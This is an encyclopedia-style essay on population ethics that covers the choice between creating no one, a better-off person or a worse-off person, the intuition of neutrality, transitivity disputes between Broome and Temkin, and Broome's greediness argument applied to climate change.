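# Creating nobody, a well-off mind or a worse-off mind: neutrality, greediness and conditional reasons

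## The three options and the usual judgements about them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Most moral questions are about how to treat people whose existence is already settled. When a couple decides whether to have a child, or a government changes what it costs to raise one, the decision helps determine who will ever exist, which makes ordinary ideas about helping and harming hard to apply. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave the subject its modern form, and much of the debate since then has focused on a few very simple examples. One of them has three options: create nobody, create someone with a good life, or create someone with a life that is less good but still good. Many people have firm views about what one may do in this case, but philosophers disagree about whether those views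 can all be true.

### The menu and the four verdicts

Suppose a couple may have no child, a child whose lifetime wellbeing will be 2, or the same child with a lifetime wellbeing of 1. Call these options N (nobody), H (higher) and L (lower), and call the set of options open to the couple their menu. Lifetime wellbeing is how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. Any positive number stands for a life worth living, so the child's life is worth living in both L and H, but better in H. Existing people, meaning those who exist whichever option the couple picks, fare equally well under all three. This assumption is unrealistic, but it leaves the child's own life as the only thing that could count for or against having her.

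The example goes back to *The Value of a Person* (1994) by Broome and Morton, and within it to the half that John Broome wrote. It represents each option as a row of numbers with one place per person, and puts the symbol Ω in the place of someone who never exists:

- N = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, Ω)
- L = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, 1)
- H = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, 2)

The first n places stand for existing people, including the couple, and the numbers in those places are the same in every row. The last place stands for the possible child. Each place stands for the same person in every row, so the child in L and the child in H are the same person.

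The usual judgements are these:

| Options open | What the couple may do |
|---|---|
| N or L | Either |
| N or H | Either |
| H or L | H only |
| N, H or L | N or H, but not L |

Broome and Morton put the thought behind the table roughly this way: it does not matter morally whether we add a person who would have a good life, but if we do add one, we must do our best for her. They find this a satisfactory guide to action in this case. However, it makes L permissible when N is the only alternative and wrong when H is also available, even though the child's life in L is the same in both situations and the couple are still free to have no child. Philosophers call this menu-dependence.

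If AI systems with welfare are possible, anyone who could build one has the same three options. They could build none, build one whose life goes well, or build one whose life goes less well but is still worth living.

### The intuition of neutrality

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the first two rows of the table in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, named this idea the intuition of neutrality, as it is now usually called. On this view, adding someone with a good life is neither good nor bad in itself, but her effects on other people count, such as bringing joy to her family or using up resources that others need.

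Few people think a couple act wrongly if they stay childless because they would be slightly better off that way, which shows how strong the intuition is. As Broome and Morton describe the common view, the couple's interests have nothing to outweigh. If the child's good life were a reason to have her, a very small gain to the couple should not be enough to outweigh it, given how much good a whole life contains.

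Broome finds the same way of thinking in public policy. Safer roads save people who go on to have children, and the wellbeing of all their descendants will generally be much greater than that of the people saved. Yet economists routinely leave the descendants out when they value road safety. Broome rejects the obvious explanation, which is that the world already has enough people and each new one leaves less for the rest. A person whose life the health service prolongs also uses resources year after year, but nobody concludes that we should be glad if she died.

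Narveson, who coined the slogan, also argued for the view. In an earlier article, which Broome and Morton summarise, he held that one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for someone, and that existing is not better for a person than never existing. He also held that we owe our duties to particular people, which implies that the couple fail nobody if they choose N.

The intuition applies to a range of wellbeing levels, which Broome calls the neutral range. This range excludes lives full of suffering. It may or may not have an upper limit, since some people think it is good to add a person with an extremely good life. The couple's example assumes that wellbeing levels 1 and 2 are both in the range. "Neutral" here means neither better nor worse. The next section proves that this cannot mean "equally good", although the two sound equivalent.

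### What is better and what one ought to do

All four verdicts in the table are about conduct, meaning what the couple may or must not do. The claim that they may choose N or H is different from the claim about value that a world with the child is neither better nor worse than a world without her, though the first is easily mistaken for the second. Some arguments in this field succeed against one claim but not the other. Broome deliberately treats neutrality as a claim about the value of states of affairs, and ends up rejecting it. He grants that the common intuition may have been about conduct all along, and that it may be defensible in that form.

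The difference matters because, on the standard view, "better than" is transitive, so if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Judgements about which of two options someone ought to choose need not follow this pattern. One can consistently say that parents ought to pick B from A and B, C from B and C, and A from A and C. Broome and Morton accept that these judgements are consistent, but add that anyone who relies on them must still explain why the parents should choose this way if they are not choosing the better option, and what they should do when all three options are available.

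A fact can be a reason for doing something without making it obligatory, so a person might think that the child's good life is a reason to have her and still hold that the couple may decline. That combination is easy to defend in ordinary life, where pregnancy and parenthood are demanding, but in the couple's case they impose no burden. Anyone who thinks that H is better than N, and that N is still permissible, has to say that the couple may pass over the better outcome even though doing so spares nobody any burden. Some people will accept that. Others will take the permissibility of N as a sign that H is not better, and so treat a judgement about conduct as evidence about value.

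### If the worse life were a bad one

If the child's wellbeing in L were −1, a life not worth living, the first row of the table would change. Nearly everyone would say that the couple must choose N over L, even though L is not worse for any existing person. Together with the intuition of neutrality, this judgement gives the procreation asymmetry, the view that the badness of a life is a reason not to create someone but the goodness of a life is no reason to create them.

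McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, separates the two halves of the asymmetry and adds a claim that most people also accept, that creating someone with a good life is permissible, other things being equal. This claim does not follow from the asymmetry. McMahan is replying to Christopher Belshaw, who accepts the asymmetry and concludes from it that creating even people with good lives is wrong. Every life contains some pain. If the pain counts against creating a child, and the pleasures neither count in favour nor make up for the pain, there is always more reason to choose N. To keep the second row of the table, a defender of the asymmetry must therefore hold that the good things in a life can offset the bad without giving a reason to start the life.

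The asymmetry is also a problem for Narveson's argument that a state can be better only if it is better for someone. If never existing cannot be worse for the happy child, it is hard to see how it could be better for the miserable one, yet almost everybody wants a reason not to create the miserable child. Narveson's point about duties handles this case better, because a couple who create a miserable child create someone with a complaint. McMahan thinks that a good life does provide a reason to create it, but a weaker one than the reason an equally bad life provides against creating it.

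### What the surveys found

Philosophers long assumed that most people share these intuitions. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested this on American participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read about a happy couple with two children who had not decided whether to have a third, then read seven facts the couple might somehow learn. They judged whether each fact was an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. Two of the facts were that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and that the child would have an especially bad and unhappy one. Nearly three quarters treated both as relevant. Only about 15 per cent gave the strictly asymmetrical answer, according to the summary in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues.

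The survey's format allows other explanations of the answers. A couple may hesitate because they fear that the child will be ill or unhappy, and the news that she will flourish removes that fear without itself being a reason to have her. Respondents choosing among three options would naturally say that such news "counts in favour". Spears also argues against the asymmetry without relying on the survey. In *Reply to Aaron*, his answer to a critic, he points out that the asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of principles that he regards as well supported, though he says that his impression of their intuitive appeal rests on informal experience with specialists.

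Caviola and colleagues asked about the value of outcomes. In one experiment 157 Americans imagined a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one person more. The scale ran from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). An extra person at the very top of the happiness scale received an average rating of 5.06, and one at the very bottom 3.08. Even an extra person with a neutral life averaged 4.23, slightly above the midpoint. A second experiment, with 369 participants, showed each of them either a happy or an unhappy addition and varied the starting point:

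| Person added | To an empty world | To a world of ten billion neutral people |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.14 |

In both experiments, participants judged adding someone happy to be about as good as adding someone unhappy was bad. The researchers had expected them to give more weight to the unhappy addition.

These results count against neutrality as a report of what most people think about value, but less heavily than the averages suggest. The happy person in the question had a life of bliss and joy at +100, the highest level the scale allowed, and Broome concedes that some people stop being neutral at that level. Participants might have answered differently about a merely decent life. The midpoint of the answer scale was labelled "equally good", so participants who thought neither world better, but did not think them equal either, had no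 way to say so. The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of the paper, and David Reinstein's summary of them records further doubts. The economist and ethicist Stijn Bruers expects people's answers to depend on which other populations are on offer, so he has only weak confidence in the finding. An anonymous evaluator objected that an average of differing moral positions may not match the position anyone holds.

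Neither survey tested the four verdicts. Spears says that his questions did not ask about permissibility, and Caviola and colleagues note that people who think one world is better may not think anyone is obliged to bring it about. A participant could rate the world with the happy child at 6 and still think it permissible for the couple to stay childless.

### One possible child or two

In the couple's case, the child in L could have had the life in H. Philosophers call such a life improvable. The third row of the table is then easy to explain, because L is worse for her than H would have been. Often this explanation does not apply. McMahan describes a woman with a condition that will leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell. If she takes medication for six weeks first, she will conceive a child with a normal sense of smell, but that child would come from a different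 conception and be a different person. Most people think she should wait. If she does not, the child she has cannot say that waiting would have been better for him, since he would never have existed.

This is a non-identity case, a choice in which the better-off and the worse-off individual would be different individuals. Parfit made the problem famous, and it challenges the intuition of neutrality. Creating either child is supposed to be neutral, yet the woman seems to do wrong if she creates the first when she could have created the second. Some philosophers accept that she does no wrong, because they think only effects on particular people matter. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit defended the opposite view, that it makes no difference whether the two children are the same individual. McMahan has taken an intermediate position, that benefits to particular people matter more but other benefits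 still matter.

Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, put two of Parfit's cases to 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon*, a self-selected group of whom half had graduate degrees. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl chooses to have a child now. In the other, a policy of depleting natural resources leaves later generations worse off but also changes who belongs to them. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), the claim that the girl acted wrongly averaged 4.05, almost exactly the midpoint, while the claim that depletion would be wrong averaged 2.53. The two cases have much the same structure, so the gap probably has little to do with identity; Doolabh and colleagues suggest that readers already had settled opinions about conservation. They also suspect that many participants either missed the philosophical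 point or had a looser notion of harm than philosophers use, since most agreed that depletion would harm future people who owe their existence to it. People thus seem to prefer H to L in some cases even when the child would be a different one, but less strongly in others. An account of why L is wrong that appeals only to the child's own loss will not cover the woman who declines to wait.

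## Whether the judgements are intransitive

A person who is neutral about adding the child, but who wants her to be as well off as possible if she exists, seems to believe that N and L are equally good, that N and H are equally good, and that H is better than L. On the usual understanding of "equally good", these beliefs contradict one another. The contradiction comes from the most natural way of explaining the four verdicts by the value of the outcomes, not from the verdicts themselves, which are about what the couple may do.

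### The constituency principle

Broome's half of Broome and Morton tries to state the intuition of neutrality precisely, as a claim about states of affairs, meaning whole possible histories of the world. Suppose two states contain the same people, except that one also contains an extra person whose life is good. The people who exist in both states are the constituency. According to what Broome calls the constituency principle, one state is at least as good as the other exactly when it is at least as good for the constituency. So if everyone in the constituency fares equally well in both states, the states are equally good, however happy the extra person is.

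Applied to the couple, the argument runs as follows:

1. The people who exist in both N and L are the existing people, who fare equally well in both. So N and L are equally good.
2. The same people exist in both N and H, and again they fare equally well. So N and H are equally good.
3. The child exists in both H and L. H is better for her and worse for nobody. So H is better than L.
4. Equal goodness is transitive. Since L is as good as N, and N is as good as H, L is as good as H.

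H would then be better than L and also exactly as good as L, which is impossible, so at least one premise is false.

The comparison of H with L is the safest of the judgements. Strictly, it does not follow from the principle as Broome words it in 1994, because neither H nor L contains an extra person. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) adds the premise that if two histories contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is the better history. Anyone who rejected this would have trouble explaining why the couple must choose H when H and L are the only options. That leaves the constituency principle and the transitivity of equal goodness open to question.

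The 1996 article also gives the argument in a more general form that does not depend on the numbers 1 and 2. Suppose that adding the child at either of two different levels of wellbeing would leave the world exactly as good as before. The two worlds that contain her would then be equally good, although she is better off in one and nobody is worse off. So there is at most one level of wellbeing at which adding her can be exactly as good as not adding her. The neutral range is supposed to cover many levels, so "neutral" cannot mean "equally good".

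Imprecise judgement cannot explain the trouble here. People often call two things equal because they cannot detect a small difference between them, and enough undetected differences add up to one that everybody can see. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, describes this as a familiar source of intransitive indifference. But the gap between the child's two possible lives can be as wide as the neutral range allows, and people who share the intuition will still be neutral about adding her with either life.

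Broome concludes that the constituency principle is false, but not that the intuition behind it is confused, at least in this example. Most people know what the couple should do when all three options are open, and the principle cannot accommodate what they know.

### A cycle with six options

In the couple's case, only the transitivity of "equally good" fails. "Better than" causes no trouble, since H and L are the only pair in which one option is better. Someone attached to the principle might accept this result, but the principle also produces cycles of "better than" in other cases. In one of Broome's examples, where an existing child gains or loses by the choice, the cycle depends on a further assumption about how to weigh the interests of two children. In another, which he calls Example 3, the cycle depends on no further assumption.

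Suppose there are three possible children, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and six options. Everyone else fares the same in all six, and Ω again marks someone who never exists.

| Option | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | Ω |
| B | 2 | Ω | Ω |
| C | 3 | Ω | 1 |
| D | Ω | Ω | 2 |
| E | Ω | 1 | 3 |
| F | Ω | 2 | Ω |

Ada is the only child who exists in both A and B. Ben exists only in A, so his wellbeing does not count in this comparison. Ada has 1 in A and 2 in B, so B is better than A. Between B and C, Cleo is the extra person, so again only Ada's wellbeing counts. She has 2 in B and 3 in C, so C is better than B. Cleo is the only child in both C and D, and in both D and E. Her wellbeing rises from 1 to 2 and then to 3, so D is better than C, and E is better than D. In the same way, Ben's wellbeing makes F better than E, and A better than F. The judgements therefore form a cycle in which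 each option is better than the one before it.

This is much worse than the contradiction in the couple's case. If an option is permissible only when no available option is better, nothing on this menu is permissible, although all six options contain only good lives. Economists also object to such cycles with the money pump argument, which Muñoz (2022) summarises in *Sources of transitivity*. Someone whose preferences follow the cycle should be willing to pay a little to swap A for B, then a little more to swap B for C, and so on until, after six payments, they have A again and less money.

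Broome needs only two of the six steps to refute the principle. A and C each contain two children, one with wellbeing 1 and the other with 3. They differ only in which children exist and which has the better life, so A and C must be equally good. Yet B is better than A, and C is better than B, so by transitivity C is better than A.

### Whether "better than" has to be transitive

All of these arguments assume transitivity, which the philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned for decades. In 1987 he used examples of this kind to argue that the betterness relation itself may be intransitive, and Broome was replying to him. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) contrasts two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what that outcome is like. Each outcome could in principle have a score, with better outcomes scoring higher, so betterness is transitive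 because "is a higher number than" is transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter in assessing an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. One set of considerations may make X better than Y, and another may make Y better than Z, even if nothing makes X better than Z.

The couple's case fits the comparative picture well. The child's wellbeing matters when the couple compare H with L, because she exists in both and one is worse for her, but it doesn't matter when they compare either with N. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin observes that many respectable moral principles have a limited scope of this kind. One is the Pareto principle as usually interpreted, which ranks one outcome above another when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Transitivity may fail whenever a principle applies to one pair of outcomes but not to another pair that shares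 an outcome with it.

Temkin's population example is less artificial than Broome's six options, and in it "better than" also fails to be transitive. Ten billion people live at a wellbeing level of 1,000 and may settle a second planet. If they choose a nearby one, ten billion new people will live there at 800, and trade will raise the original population to 1,100. If they choose a more hospitable one, the same new people will live at 1,100, but the cost will bring the original population down to 800. Settling the nearby planet looks better than settling nowhere, since the original people gain and nobody loses. Settling the hospitable planet looks worse than settling nowhere, because the original people lose and the new people's happiness does not make up for it. But the two settlements look equally good compared with each other, because the same twenty billion people exist in both, half at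 1,100 and half at 800. On these judgements, the nearby settlement is better than settling nowhere, and settling nowhere is better than the hospitable settlement, yet the nearby settlement is not better than the hospitable one. Temkin thinks many people would make all of these judgements. He accepts that the person-affecting view behind them gives implausible results in non-identity cases.

Temkin also argues against transitivity from cases outside population ethics. He has asked audiences around the world whether a given pain would be better or worse than a slightly milder one that lasted two, three or five times as long, and he estimates that over 95 per cent prefer the shorter pain. He has also asked them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, the other with sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over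 95 per cent prefer the life without torture. But a long enough series of trades of the kind they rejected in the first case leads from the torture to the extra mosquito bite. Each trade makes the life worse, so transitivity implies that the life with torture is better. Temkin used to conclude from such cases that "better than" is not transitive. He now makes the weaker claim that transitivity is one of several very plausible principles that cannot all be true, and that it is hard to say which to give up.

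Broome thinks we cannot give up the transitivity of "better than". "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall". On his view, calling one outcome at least as good as another means that it has no less goodness. If X has no less goodness than Y, and Y has no less than Z, then X has no less than Z, which makes X at least as good as Z. "To the left of" is intransitive among people sitting round a table, but there is no property of leftness that one person has more of than another. People's judgements about what is better may be intransitive even after their best efforts to correct them. Broome says such judgements are not really about betterness, and that people should express them in other terms, perhaps as judgements about what one ought to do.

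The derivation is valid if each outcome has an amount of goodness that stays the same from one comparison to the next, and Temkin does not dispute this. In *Reply to Persson* he himself proves that if value depends only on an outcome's internal features, and two outcomes differ in value, a third outcome may equal either of them in value but not both. With N as the third outcome and H and L as the other two, this is Broome's argument about the couple. But Temkin disputes that outcomes have fixed amounts of goodness. He grants that people may use "better" in a way that makes it transitive by definition. However, we can also ask which of two outcomes one has most reason, impartially, to rank as more desirable, given everything that bears on comparing those two, and the meaning of "better" cannot settle whether the answers to that question are transitive.

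The two philosophers therefore partly agree. Both allow that a careful person's pairwise judgements might be circular, and Broome denies only that such judgements are about goodness. His grammatical argument seems to change the subject of the disagreement without settling it, because a critic can now ask whether there is any such property as the goodness of a whole outcome.

Muñoz finds a further gap in the argument, which is that even if every outcome has a fixed value, transitivity follows only if those values are ordered like numbers on a scale. He borrows an example from Toby Handfield, who invented the word "ertnog". One person is more ertnog than another if they are at least two inches taller, or if the two are less than two inches apart in height and the first is heavier. Take three people who are 71, 72 and 73 inches tall and weigh 80, 75 and 70 kilograms. The shortest is more ertnog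 than the middle one, who is more ertnog than the tallest, who is more ertnog than the shortest, even though everyone's height and weight are fixed. Broome could reply that ertnogness, like leftness, is not a genuine property that things can have more or less of. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that goodness is such a property, which is what he set out to show.

Broome has a separate reply to Temkin about the six options. Temkin explains failures of transitivity by saying that the relevant criterion changes from one comparison to another. But the criterion is Ada's wellbeing both between A and B and between B and C. Since the criterion hasn't changed, Temkin has offered no reason to doubt that C is better than A, and yet A and C are equally good.

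The constituency principle does not apply directly to A and C, because each contains a child whom the other lacks. Temkin could therefore say that this pair calls for an impersonal criterion, on which only the pattern of wellbeing matters, so that the criterion does change after all. He would then have to accept that A and C are equally good even though B is better than one and worse than the other, but he is already prepared to deny that equally good outcomes must compare in the same way with everything else. This reply is still uncomfortable because of Ada, whose life is the only one that A and C have in common and is two points better in C. Her wellbeing decided the comparisons of A with B and of B with C, so Temkin would have to explain why it stops counting when A is compared directly with C.

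If Ada's wellbeing does continue to count instead, C is better than A, and by the same reasoning E is better than C (because of Cleo) and A is better than E (because of Ben). The three options in this cycle would be indistinguishable without the children's names. Muñoz constructs a cycle of the same form, with one shared person in each pair, and shows that it needs no shifting criterion. It is enough to give each outcome a fixed list of numbers, with gaps for people who never exist, and to compare two outcomes only at places where both lists have a number. His account thus avoids Broome's objection to Temkin, but it only explains how such a cycle can arise and doesn't help someone who has to pick one of the six options.

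Rejecting transitivity would not help the constituency principle much. The principle is false if "better than" is transitive, and if it isn't, someone who relies on the principle can face a choice in which every option is worse than another.

### The verdicts as choices

The couple's verdicts do not have this drawback, because each leaves at least one option permissible. L is wrong whenever H is available, and every other choice is permissible. Economists who study choice use several conditions to test whether such a set of verdicts is consistent, and the best known are two that Amartya Sen named alpha and beta.

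The verdicts satisfy alpha, the condition that whatever is permissible on a menu stays permissible when other options are removed. Only N and H are permissible on the full menu, so they are the only options to check. Both stay permissible if L is removed, N stays permissible if H is removed, and H stays permissible if N is removed.

As an example of a violation, imagine a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium one if her host adds a large slice. Her rule permits the medium slice when the large one is available, but not when the large one is removed. Her choices make sense given her rule, but we can't predict them just from how she compares the small and medium slices with each other.

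The couple's choices are easier to predict. They also satisfy a condition economists call gamma, under which an option that is permissible on each of two menus is permissible on the combined menu. N and H are each permissible in both of their pairwise comparisons, and both are permissible on the full menu. L is permissible against N but not against H, so gamma does not require it to be permissible on the full menu. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) recounts Sen's proof that choices satisfying both alpha and gamma are exactly those derivable from comparisons between pairs. In the couple's case, H beats L and nothing else beats anything. All four verdicts follow if an option is permissible whenever no available option beats it.

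Path independence requires that choosing from a menu in stages give the same result as choosing all at once. Choosing in stages means splitting the menu into parts, keeping whatever is permissible in each part, and then choosing among everything kept. Suppose the couple first consider N and L. Both are permissible, so they keep both, and when they add H the permissible options are N and H. If they begin with H and L, they keep only H, and adding N makes N and H permissible again. If they begin with N and H, they keep both, and adding L changes nothing. All three orders give the same result as choosing from the full menu at once.

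Beta is the condition that the verdicts violate. According to beta, if two options are both permissible on some menu, then adding more options leaves either both of them permissible or neither. N and L are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding H makes L wrong and leaves N permissible.

Beta is appealing if one assumes that options are permissible together because they are equally good. Anything better than L would then also be better than N, so a new option could not rule out one without ruling out the other. More generally, if the couple gave every option a single score and were permitted to choose any available option with the highest score, their choices would always satisfy beta. The four verdicts violate beta, so they cannot come from such a scoring. The constituency argument supports the same conclusion, but this argument needs no premise about goodness.

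Broome sees no harm in the violation, and says that a theory which respects the intuition needs it. He says this about a two-step procedure, proposed by the economist Partha Dasgupta, that delivers all four verdicts. First, for each possible population, one picks the best option containing exactly those people. H and L have the same population, so H goes forward and L does not. N also goes forward, as the only option with its population. The existing people then choose among those options, giving less weight to the wellbeing of anyone else. If that weight is zero, N and H tie. If H is unavailable, L goes forward instead and ties with N. The procedure therefore violates beta without any intransitive betterness relation. Broome is less happy with the reasons behind it. Dasgupta compares possible people to outsiders who have a weaker claim on a community than its members do, but a weaker claim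 is still a claim, and the procedure reproduces the verdicts only if that claim gets no weight. Broome also thinks the comparison misdescribes the intuition, which was that the child has no interest in being created, not that she has an interest others may ignore.

Even if the couple's judgements are stated in terms of value, only the transitivity of "equally good" fails. Broome holds that it is a contradiction to say that H is better than L and that both are exactly as good as N. But he allows that a relation can still be a basis for sensible advice if it is quasi-transitive, meaning that "better than" is transitive even though "equally good" may not be. In the couple's case, "better than" applies to only one pair, so it cannot form a circle. Among Ada, Ben and Cleo it does form a circle, so the relation is not even quasi-transitive and is not a basis for sensible advice.

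People who treat some options as incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, routinely violate beta. Suppose a student can train as a lawyer or a violinist and thinks neither career is better. She would still think so if the violin school offered her a small scholarship. She therefore doesn't regard the careers as equally good, because then the scholarship would make the violin better. If her only options are law and the violin without the scholarship, she may choose either. If the school then offers her the scholarship, it would be foolish to take the place without it, but law is as reasonable as before. Law corresponds to N, the violin with the scholarship to H, and the violin without it to L.

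Nobody thinks the student is irrational, and her view of the two careers has not changed. The new offer makes one of them a bad choice because it is plainly better. The couple's menu-dependence is of the same mild kind. Adding H can make it wrong to choose L without changing how L compares with N. Anyone who objects to the couple's verdicts merely because they violate beta will therefore have to object to a great deal of ordinary choice as well. The parallel does not show that N and L really are incommensurate, a claim about value that needs its own defence. More serious forms of menu-dependence, including failures of alpha, appear when existing people also gain or lose.

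### Swapping one option at a time

Choices made in sequence raise a further worry. Suppose the couple plan to choose H and then consider having no child instead. Between H and N either is permissible, so they switch to N. Later they consider L, with N as the only alternative. Again either is permissible, and they switch to L. In two apparently innocent steps, they have exchanged the child's better life for her worse one. Path independence does not prevent this, because it concerns a chooser who carries every permissible option forward, and the couple dropped H after the first step. The usual reply is that a chooser can take past options into account. The couple can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down, which lets them stop at N but not go on to L. If H is still available when L comes up, they do not need the rule, because L is wrong when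 the options are N, H and L. The case is harder if H is no longer available. A critic will say that the couple are now in the same position as people who never had H, and that L deprives the child of nothing she could still have had. That seems right if they lost H through bad luck. But if they gave it up intending to choose L afterwards, doing so in two steps does not excuse choosing L when they could have had H.

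## Incommensurate value and Broome's greediness argument

The contradiction in the couple's case came from reading "neutral" as "equally good", so the obvious repair is to treat N as incommensurate with both L and H instead, as law was with both versions of the violin course. H can then be better than L without contradiction, because "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive. Broome takes his example of incommensurate options from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student could stay in France with a mother who desperately needed him or leave for Britain to fight with the Free French. The two options served such different values that, plausibly, nobody could weigh them precisely against each other.

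The repair fully works for the couple's menu, because the four verdicts require only that H is better than L and that no other option is better than any other. Broome agrees that the intuition of neutrality survives this example. His objection concerns cases in which an existing person also gains or loses, which the couple's case is stipulated to exclude. Almost every real decision about having children affects somebody who already exists, so a defender of neutrality cannot set such cases aside.

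### A loss that disappears

Rabinowicz's *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) sets out the argument with four possible worlds. Adam and Eve exist in all of them, and a dash marks a world where Cain never exists. Wellbeing levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range.

| Person | World A | World B | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eve | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
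| Cain | – | 1 | 3 | – |

1. B is A with Cain added at a neutral level. So A and B are incommensurate, and in particular A is not better than B.
2. B and C contain the same three people. In C, Eve has 1 less than in B and Cain has 2 more, so total wellbeing is higher, and everyone has an equal share of it. So C is better than B.
3. Suppose A were better than C. C is better than B, so by transitivity A would be better than B, which step 1 rules out. So A is not better than C. In other words, C is not worse than A.

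A and C cannot be equally good either, since A would again be better than B. Comparing both with world D shows that C is not better than A. A is better than D, because Eve has 4 in A and 3 in D while Adam has the same in both. If C were better than A, it would therefore also be better than D. But C is D with Cain added at a neutral level, so C and D are incommensurate. So A and C are incommensurate too.

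Compared directly, though, C seems worse than A. Eve has lost something, Adam has gained nothing, and the only other change is that Cain has been added, which is supposed to be neutral. As Broome puts it, "A bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing." Yet adding Cain has cancelled Eve's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels the good and bad things that come with it. If Eve's wellbeing rises from 1 to 2 and Cain comes into existence at 1, a parallel argument shows that the world has not become better. Leaving someone out has the same effect, since anyone who chooses A over C spares Eve her loss but does not choose a better world.

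A critic of the argument would probably have to deny step 2, since the other steps need only transitivity and the definition of a neutral range. Rabinowicz thinks that denying it would disfavour added people in an unacceptable way. Broome assumes even less. He needs only the claim that a gain to the worst-off person can sometimes be large enough to outweigh another person's loss, which few people would deny and which doesn't require adding up wellbeing across people. Returning to the view that A and B are equally good would not help, as Frick (2017) notes in *On the survival of humanity*, because C would then be better than A, and a loss and a neutral addition would together make an improvement.

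### How much an addition can cancel

The wider the neutral range, the more an addition can cancel. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, gives a formula that makes this exact for a family of theories he calls critical-range views. Take any wellbeing level q in the neutral range, subtract it from the wellbeing wᵢ of each person i who exists in world X, and add up the results:

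v(X) = Σ (wᵢ − q)

One world is at least as good as another if its value is at least as great for every q in the range. If each world has the greater value at some levels of q, the worlds are incommensurate. In Rabinowicz's table, A's value is 7 − 2q and C's is 9 − 3q. C has the greater value when q is below 2, and A does when q is above 2. The range includes levels on both sides of 2, so neither world is better.

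Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10. A new person with wellbeing 3 then contributes anything between −7 and 3, depending on q. Adding her can cancel any loss to other people smaller than 3 and any gain smaller than 7. Adding a thousand such people can cancel a loss or gain a thousand times as large.

Thornley points out that, on critical-range views, even adding lives with no good or bad components can neutralise goodness and badness. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, adding ten people who spend their whole lives in a coma, with wellbeing set at 0, would cancel any gain to others smaller than 100. This is harder to accept than the result about Cain, because the comas contain nothing to set against anyone's gain, whereas a defender of incommensurateness can at least set Cain's good life against Eve's loss.

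### Global warming

Rabinowicz also gives a larger example. In one world, Adam and Eve have 30 and 40. In the other, they and a hundred additional people have 3 each. At q = 1 the first world has a value of 68 and the second 204, while at q = 3 the values are 64 and 0. If both levels are in the neutral range, the worlds are incommensurate, even though Adam and Eve are far worse off in the second. Rabinowicz concedes that the step-by-step argument is less compelling here. It needs the premise that raising a hundred people from 1 to 3 outweighs losses of 27 and 37 to Adam and Eve, and some people will deny that many small gains can outweigh two very large losses.

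Broome thinks decisions about climate have this structure. *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites estimates by Tamma Carleton and others that climate change will kill around seven million people in the year 2100 on a pessimistic scenario, and around 1.5 million with moderately strenuous efforts to slow warming. Climate change will also alter how many people ever live. People who die young will not have the children they would have had, and rising seas will force millions to move, which affects how many children they have. No known mechanism returns a population to its earlier path after a disturbance, so even a small change is likely to persist through all later generations. Broome does not predict whether the population will be larger or smaller, and his argument works either way.

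If neutrality is greedy, we cannot leave out changes in population, as people imagine we can, and conclude that global warming is bad because of all the people it will kill. The bigger the change in population, the more harm it can cancel, and global warming will probably cause a very big change. Broome concludes that anyone who accepts a neutral range must regard global warming as probably neutral, and so too almost any policy that affects the size of the population, including a change in taxes. He finds this absurd, so he gives up the intuition of neutrality as a claim about goodness.

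The real comparison is more complicated than the table because warming will prevent some people from existing as well as adding others. Rabinowicz says that the conclusion would need its own argument here, and credits Broome with the point. On Thornley's formula, only the net difference in numbers matters. If two worlds contain equally many people, the choice of q doesn't affect which has the greater value, so the worlds are never incommensurate, even if they contain different people. The absurdity therefore depends on Broome's demographic prediction that warming will change the total number of people substantially, which seems likely.

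Broome considers counting later wellbeing for less than earlier wellbeing, to keep distant population effects from dominating. But a discount rate high enough to help would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. Discounting for time also doesn't address the source of the problem, which is a change in the number of people.

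### What "neutral" was supposed to mean

Rabinowicz replies that the greediness argument depends on an ambiguity. A change is neutral in a weak sense if it never makes a world better or worse than it would otherwise have been. A change that is neutral in a strong sense also preserves every comparison, so if one world is better than another, it is still better after the change. A strongly neutral change cannot offset a loss, just as adding zero cannot. But a world with Cain in it is not exactly as good as the same world without him, so his addition is neutral only in the weak sense, which does not rule out offsetting a loss.

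This answers the argument as Broome first gave it. *Weighing Lives* (2004) introduces the intuition weakly, as the claim that adding a person has no positive or negative value in itself. The stronger idea, that adding a person does not count against other values, appears later, when Broome criticises incommensurateness. Frick observes that a definition in Broome's *Climate Matters* (2012) includes the stronger idea from the start. Under that definition, a world that is better than another for the people who exist in both is better overall, provided any added people are in the neutral range. Frick objects that this settles the dispute by definition.

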